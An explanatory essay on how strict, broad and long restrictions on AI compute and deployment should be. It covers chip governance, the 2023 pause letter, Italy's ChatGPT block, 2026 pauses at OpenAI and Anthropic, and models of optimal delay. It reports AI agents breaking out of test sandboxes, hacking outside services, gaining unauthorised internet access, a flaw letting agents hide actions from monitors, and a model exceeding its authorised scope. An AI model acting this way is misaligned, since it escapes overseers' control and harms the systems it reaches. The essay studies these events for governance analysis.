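# How strict, how broad and how long should restrictions on AI compute and deployment be?

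## What can be restricted, and what has to be decided?

Restrictions on AI compute and deployment limit how much computing power goes into AI, which models developers may train, and what people may do with the finished models. Governments can impose them by law, and companies can adopt them voluntarily, as some have done by pausing parts of their training. They range from blunt measures, such as a ban on selling certain chips abroad, to narrow ones, such as an audit that a new model must pass before customers get it.

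The argument for restrictions starts from risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes criminals and state-linked attackers who already use AI in their operations. It also says that developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The evidence is much thinner for other risks, especially loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early risks rules that do nothing or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

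### What developers do with compute

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. During training, the developer feeds in text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. For a leading model, the main stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A lighter stage, post-training, then refines the model.

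Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for AI. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. No publicly known model had reached that level when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field.

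Inference is running the trained model to answer requests. One answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model produces a great many of them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference for its products and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a finished model. A limit on final training runs may therefore leave most research compute unrestricted.

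The distinction between training and inference is also getting harder to use in law. Newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers have found that using more compute at this stage often improves the answers without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing rules that rely on training compute and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary.

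Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally for customers or internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems write experimental code or launch training runs. User reports, press coverage and outside tests provide evidence about external releases, but outsiders have no such evidence about internal use unless the company discloses it.

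Internal deployment matters most when the work is AI research. An agent that designs experiments for the next model uses inference compute but serves no customer, so a rule that treats all inference as harmless customer service would miss it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how each company divides its compute among pre-training, experiments, internal inference and external deployment, because a shift towards internal inference could mean that AI is taking over more of the research. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside oversight of these deployments is limited.

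### Why compute is a handle for regulators

A government could try to influence AI by controlling data, algorithms, skilled people or chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling chips is the most workable option. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm (the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed). Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed.

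AI chips also come from only a few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. These market shares are some years old and may have changed.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, so a rule addressed to a handful of cloud companies would reach them too.

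Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute rules have limits. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needs. Researchers with $200 and a single chip removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. Once a model exists, a copy can run on modest hardware that inspectors are unlikely to find. Compute rules therefore suit dangers that come from a few enormous general-purpose models, but work poorly against small specialised ones.

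### Where a restriction can act

Chip supply is the earliest point at which AI can be restricted. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. A limit on supply restricts harmless uses of the chips as well as harmful ones, and it doesn't remove the chips buyers already have.

A limit on training runs is more selective. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, gives the example of a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Smaller models and new uses of old ones could stay legal. Such a ban relies on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

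Governments could instead limit the use of models in AI research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively proposes making companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. Companies could keep training models under this rule, but they could not immediately use the newest one to help build its successor.

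Release to customers is the last stage a regulator can restrict. A regulator could, for instance, require a developer to submit audit results before a large-scale deployment, and have its cloud provider withhold the compute until it does. This can help limit misuse by the public, but the company remains free to train the model and use it in-house. Kwon and Casper find this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill whose penalties apply only when a system leaves the company.

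Some proposals apply to more than one of these points. A compute floor requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to a named use. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. A risk ceiling caps the estimated chance of catastrophe, say at 1% a month for each company, and lets the company decide how to stay below it.

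### The decisions, with an invented case

Wherever a restriction acts, its drafters have to decide how far it cuts the activity below what would otherwise happen (its stringency); which actors, models and activities it covers (its scope); and what date, event or measurement starts it (its trigger). They also have to decide how long it lasts, what ends it and how to enforce it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates enforcement from verification by analogy with tax. Enforcement is like withholding tax from wages, which prevents a violation in advance, while verification is like auditing last year's accounts, which finds violations that have already happened.

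Suppose a developer has one million AI chips, half doing research and half serving customers, and its fleet quadruples every year, which is about the growth that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The government then limits research to 25% of the fleet for one year. Research immediately drops from 500,000 chips to 250,000. But the fleet doubles every six months, so research is back to 500,000 chips after six months and reaches one million after twelve, when it would otherwise have reached two million. Throughout the year, research compute is six months behind where it would have been without the rule. At this growth rate, cutting the research share from $s_0$ to $s_1$ delays research compute by $12\log_4(s_0/s_1)$ months.

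| Invented rule | Research chips on day one | Research chips after a year | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | none |
| Research capped at 25% of the fleet | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 6 months |
| Stricter: capped at 5% | 50,000 | 200,000 | about 20 months |
| Narrower: only final training runs, cut from 10% of the fleet to 5% | 450,000 | 1,800,000 | about 1 month |
| Poorly enforced: 25% on paper, 35% in fact | 350,000 | 1,400,000 | about 3 months |

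The narrower rule achieves little because this developer uses four-fifths of its research compute for other things, and it would achieve nothing if the developer moved the freed chips to experiments. Under the poorly enforced rule, the developer reports a tenth of its chips as serving customers but uses them for research, which halves the rule's effect. Scope also includes which developers are covered. If a second developer of the same size is exempt, the two together lose only half as much research compute as they would if the rule covered both, and the exempt developer gains six months on its rival.

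A later trigger leaves the setback at six months. If the rule starts a year from now, though, those months come when the models are more capable, so researchers have better models to study and a mistake could cost more. The exit has effects of its own. On the day the one-year rule lapses, the developer can move chips back from customer service and go from one million research chips to two million at once. Critics of pauses call such a reserve of compute or methods an overhang. If the government raised the cap by five percentage points a quarter instead, the return from 25% to 50% would take fifteen months. (Only the growth rate here comes from an estimate of anything real, and research compute is at best a rough stand-in for progress.)

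### What a restriction is for, and what it costs

How strict, broad and long a restriction should be depends on its aim. One aim is to give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems before those systems become dangerous. Researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so some participants in the 2023 debate favoured what Alexander calls a surgical pause, which would start just before dangerous AI arrives and last no longer than the lead over less careful rivals allows. The weakness of this plan is that nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the lead is. A restriction with this aim should also exempt safety work.

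Giving society time to adapt is a different goal. David Manheim, another participant, wanted a pause that lasts until governments have a working agency to monitor new models, which suggests starting the pause early and ending it once the agency is working rather than on a set date. Limiting only release could work against this goal if companies built up capability internally and then released it all at once. The AI Futures Project cites as an advantage of its nine-month rule that the public would probably get new models before the companies used them for research.

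Preventing misuse requires narrower measures aimed at particular capabilities and users, and these may have to last as long as the capability is dangerous and defences are lacking. They must also be in place before release, at least for models with published weights, which the developer cannot recall. Slowing training adds little unless the company's security is too weak to prevent theft of the model, a weakness that Sastry and colleagues list among the justifications for slowing down.

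Finally, a government may only want to keep the option to stop. Al Ramiah and colleagues (one of whom works at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt) propose preparing chip registries, licences and tamper-proof hardware limits so that states could halt training above a threshold if they decided to. This requires early and broad enforcement, but the limit itself can start out loose.

The downsides of restrictions also depend on how strict, broad and long they are. Stricter rules sacrifice more of the benefits of AI, especially when they affect customers. Sastry and colleagues cite research that puts the digital economy at about a tenth of US output, and they attribute much of its growth to people mostly not needing permission to use computing. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, guesses that there is a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50% chance that a world without AI meets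 disaster or steep decline within a century. These guesses explain how someone can fear AI and still want any pause to be short.

How much of its lead a country loses depends mainly on how long a restriction lasts and whether it also covers rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods. On that estimate, a US restriction that leaves China out could last a year at most before China caught up. The group adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so a slowdown spent on security might leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters.

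Strong enforcement concentrates power. An authority that decides who gets compute and how fast a whole field moves has power that societies rarely give officials, and companies may try to capture it for their own ends. This was Quintin Pope's main objection in the 2023 debate. He would accept rules that help small developers catch up, but oppose those that concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer firms. Someone who shares his worry will prefer a restriction that treats all large developers alike, such as a compute floor, to one that relies on an official to judge each company's risk, even if the official's judgement would on average match the danger more closely.

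## What restrictions have been tried on AI so far?

The best-known proposal to pause AI never took effect. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted labs to spend the time writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The letter did not include a way to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or a test for when training could resume.

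No major lab stopped, so the letter provides no evidence about what a six-month pause would do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected the letter, saying it ignored technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Google announced in May 2023 that it was training its next model, Gemini.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

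On March 30, 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. A leak ten days earlier had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, and that it did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by cutting off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

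In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order and set April 30 as the deadline for most of them. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after giving users more information and a way to object to the use of their data in training. The Garante gave OpenAI until September 30 to introduce a full age-verification system, so the block ended before the company had met every condition.

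In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's block on ChatGPT affected programmers. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. They then compared the change in Italian output after the block with the change elsewhere over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes effects shared equally by all the countries, such as weekends, but it assumes that without the block, Italian output would have moved in line with output elsewhere. They found that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

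Part of the recovery probably came from people getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They compared Italy with a "synthetic Italy", a weighted average of other countries that had tracked the real one before the block. Use of bypass tools rose significantly in Italy relative to this average. They concluded that users quickly found ways around the restriction but lost working time doing it.

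Their follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), casts doubt on the 50% figure. It extended the sample to more than 36,000 GitHub users and examined the quality of the code as well as the quantity. Without ChatGPT, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Since the block seems to have helped some programmers and hurt others, the first study's figure is a poor guide to how much harm a longer restriction would do. The first study is more useful as evidence that customers in one country can easily evade a restriction when the service still runs everywhere else.

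### OpenAI stops and restarts training

Companies placed most of the restrictions of 2026 on themselves. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

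OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards it for doing well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters in any run that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It checked each of these workloads before letting it resume. Customers kept their access because the pause did not affect the inference that serves them, as tbreak points out.

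OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer. The company first wanted to do smaller runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began with the July 20 shutdown, it lasted 39 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

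OpenAI describes the cost of this work as great but gives only one figure. The company now runs automated monitors on its models' internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and it estimates that they use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor. This ongoing compute use is separate from whatever the company lost while training was paused.

OpenAI had publicly promised to slow or stop development whenever it found that "proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", and it said the summer pause was an application of that promise. But OpenAI itself decides which risks are unacceptable. Gina Neff, head of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, dismissed the announcement as "safety by press release", according to tbreak. She questioned whether measures that companies adopt by choice can work if no government supervises them.

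A second pause began 23 days after the large run restarted. On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

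Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI fixed the problems they found. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than finding no route at all.

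Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published in October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls the September pause "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

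The need for a second pause so soon counts against OpenAI's first exit test, which did not catch the configuration error. To its credit, the company found the problem and paused again, and it says it contained the incident.

### Holding models back from users

OpenAI also limited access to its models, in one case for its own staff. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

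OpenAI had set the trigger for its restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one requires. A model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier lab has slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

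On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating but judged its safeguards good enough for a release. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. OpenAI planned to extend access to more people working on cyber defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but gave no date. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get it to do forbidden cyber work, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, but did not estimate how often.

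In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI can still use the model in-house, where a tendency to exceed its instructions may matter just as much.

There is little evidence about the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* calls Fable "now-banned" in passing, which doesn't establish what triggered the suspension or the terms of Fable's return. A newer version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic.

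### Anthropic drops a pledge, then delays a model

Anthropic used to have the firmest public commitment to pause. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios reports that Anthropic rolled this back in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

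Anthropic nevertheless slowed down several times that year. According to Tech Trenches, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a company post of August 31, said that Anthropic had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. It had also halted external cyber evaluations. Two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) publicly committed to slowing the pace at which AI companies improve their models' capabilities.

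The largest step came on November 30. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its CEO, Amodei, said that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by January (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. It added a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

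Anthropic has given some details of how it is using the time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted clusters to make model weights harder to steal. The number of fixes indicates effort but doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be.

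The delay is also only partial. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time, but not all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew the original date and will know when pre-training starts. Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on October 26 for its stock-market listing, that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month. This is a partial check because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed in some way. Tech Trenches also points out that the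 release pause covers only some newer models and lasts until Anthropic has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and that other models came out on schedule in September and November.

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its safety practices, with evaluators working inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports the idea, writes on his blog thezvi that the labs are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

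Nobody has measured what the delays cost. Amodei called them "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Its shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

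### The European Commission's power over market access

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it across the European Union. The Commission can fine providers that refuse. It can first open a dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

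The power rests on duties for providers of the most capable models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models against attacks and report serious incidents, according to Business Standard. The Commission can act directly on safety grounds, whereas Italy's regulator had to use data-protection law in 2023. But the Commission's power concerns models on the European market, so it would do little about a model that an American company keeps for its own research. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in the US bill. The Act also sets no length for a restriction and leaves the conditions for lifting one to be decided case by case.

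### How the lengths were chosen

| Restriction | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | At least 6 months, never begun | No test given |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | 4 weeks | Conditions set by the regulator |
| OpenAI's summer RL pause | 2 weeks | OpenAI's approval of each workload |
| OpenAI's largest run | Up to 39 days | OpenAI's new safety requirements |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Repairs after agents tested the defences |
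| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least 6 weeks, under way in early December | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic's release pause | Open, under way in early December | Better misuse classifiers |

The restrictions in Italy and at OpenAI lasted as long as the fixes took. These were mostly jobs that engineers or lawyers knew how to do, such as isolating a network or publishing a privacy notice, which helps explain why all of these restrictions ended within six weeks. They are weak evidence about how long a pause researchers would need to solve a problem they do not yet understand. OpenAI asked for more evidence of alignment before it restarted its largest run, but it has not published a threshold that outsiders could use to judge when there was enough.

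Anthropic began by naming a minimum length of six weeks. Amodei calls that substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months, according to Mathur. The AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months would leave less room. This reasoning concerns how long a company can delay without falling behind its competitors. Anthropic has left open how long the safety work needs by reserving the right to extend the delay.

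A six-week delay also holds back more progress when AI is improving quickly. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as nearly twelve weeks would have at the slower pace, not counting the progress that smaller research projects recover.

The AI Futures Project thinks all of this is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Anthropic's plan a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei believes that AI companies can build the technology safely if they make the right choices, and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The gap between six weeks and many years comes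 mostly from disagreement about how hard alignment is, which a few weeks of security repairs cannot resolve.

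## How long a delay is worth its cost?

Delaying a dangerous AI system gives researchers more time to make it safe. But meanwhile, people keep dying of diseases that the system might have helped to cure, and the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. A few philosophers and economists have built models to find when further delay does more harm than good. Their numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the models help explain how one person can favour a delay of weeks and another a delay of decades.

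### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. For example, a world with nuclear weapons has some chance of nuclear war every year. Step risk comes from moving to a new level of capability, however long the move takes. If launching an AI system has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, launching it a year later has the same chance unless someone uses the year to make it safer.

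Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that state risk is a reason not to slow technology down in general. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. With faster progress, the world passes through the same levels but spends less time at each, so the total risk falls, provided that advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Stopping progress wouldn't prevent it, because the yearly risk would stay above zero forever. A world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

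They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall as technology advances. In a revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may well be high.

This is a good argument against halting all technology permanently, but it applies much less to a restriction that slows AI while safety research continues, because the result assumes that everything speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the yearly risk is $A_t x_t$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and $x_t=(1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety measures that improve with time, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the yearly risks add up to 2 over all time, and the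 chance of survival is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the risks add up without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

Step risk also weakens the case for speed. If each new technology carries a one-time risk, reaching it sooner does not reduce that risk. A delay can, but only if people use the time well.

### When to stop waiting

A 2021 model by Binder combines state risk and step risk. In it, humanity can at any time launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. If the launch succeeds, humanity is safe for good, and if it fails, everyone dies. Until the launch, humanity faces some chance of extinction each year from other causes. The only aim is to maximize the chance of long-term survival.

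*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) concludes that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. Suppose a launch today has an 80% chance of success and another year of research would raise that to 84%. That is a proportional increase of 5%, so it is worth waiting the year if the chance of extinction in the meantime is below about 5%.

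If the risk of a failed launch, $P$, falls exponentially at rate $r$ a year and the background risk is $\delta$ a year, Binder's condition becomes $P=\delta/(\delta+r)$. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and $r=0.1$, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take 39 years. With the same $r$, a government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, would launch when the launch risk reached 9%.

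### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom instead aims to maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view because it leaves out people who may never be born. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, better medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability $x$ of killing everyone would raise life expectancy whenever $(1-x)\times 1400>40$, which holds for any risk below 97%.

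The 97% figure comes from comparing only two options, launching today and never launching, so it is not a recommendation to launch at that risk. If waiting is also possible, the acceptable risk is usually far lower.

In the timing model, $m_0=1/40$ is the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1=1/1400$ is the rate after a successful one. The launch risk starts at $p_0$ and falls to $P(t)=p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. The expected number of years a person has left is then

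$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that follow a success. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to keep waiting as long as

$$P>\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

The same rule can be written as $rP>m_0(1-P)-m_1$. The left side is the amount by which another year of waiting lowers the launch risk. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount because the year spent waiting is itself a year of life.

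The waits below follow from this rule for a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate of safety progress, $r$ | Fall in risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% | none |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | 4 years |
| 0.08 | 8% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 3 years |

At $r=0.1$, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait. Even so, each person's chance of living to see a successful launch would rise from 50% to 64%.

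The wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because little risk soon remains to remove. It is also short when progress is very slow, because another year of research then removes less risk than people face from ordinary causes of death, so those now alive do better to take the risk early. At rates in between, the wait is longer because each additional year removes enough risk to justify it. With a starting risk of 50%, no rate of progress justifies a wait of more than about ten years in this basic model.

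A higher starting risk lengthens the wait. At a starting risk of 95%, the model's optimal wait is about 16 years if $r=0.1$ and 31 years if $r=0.01$. Launching immediately is optimal in the model only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year.

### How the assumptions change the answer

Bostrom tests several variations on the basic model. The next table gives the waits that follow from his formulas, again from a starting risk of 50%. The last row uses Binder's condition instead.

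| What counts | $r=0.01$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | none | 9.5 years | 3 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29 years | 12 years | 3.1 years |
| Same discount, and life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Success adds only 20 years of life | 74 years | 20 years | 4.1 years |
| Only humanity's survival, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 170 years | 39 years | 6.2 years |

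Discounting means giving a year of life less weight the further away it is. This shrinks the value of the centuries that a successful launch might add, but hardly changes the value of the next few years, which a failed launch would take away. People who discount the future should therefore wait longer. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead lead them to launch sooner, because they don't want to put off the improvement.

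The prospect of a better life shortens the wait only up to a point. With the 3% discount and $r=0.1$, a life ten times as good shortens it to 4 years, and an infinitely good one to 3.4 years. Some wait is still worthwhile because it improves the odds of getting that life.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, so extra centuries may be worth less to them than the years they already expect. With the level of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the 6.7-year wait in the table becomes about 8.5 years.

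The weight given to future generations has a far larger effect. If only humanity's long-term survival matters, deaths during the wait don't count against waiting, and the wait at $r=0.1$ is about four times as long as in the basic case. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction.

The moral assumptions matter least when safety progress is fast. At $r=1$, the waits in the table range from about two and a half to just over six years, while at $r=0.01$ they range from zero to 170 years. Two people with very different values could therefore agree on a delay of a few years if they both expected it to make AI much safer.

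The model's death rate is probably too high for a short delay. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year so that they live 40 more years on average. But he also reports that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths from old age evenly over the coming decades. With a death rate of 0.75%, the wait at $r=0.1$ would be about 21 years instead of 9.5. The true wait would be somewhat shorter because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged.

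The preferred delay also depends on how long a person has left to live. By the same formula, someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years at $r=0.1$, while someone with 10 years left should want a launch almost at once. Bostrom infers that giving extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, because sick and old people have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the opposing view that a life of about seventy years is already full and later years add little, which would lengthen the delay a good deal. He argues that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness.

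### Growth against the risk of extinction

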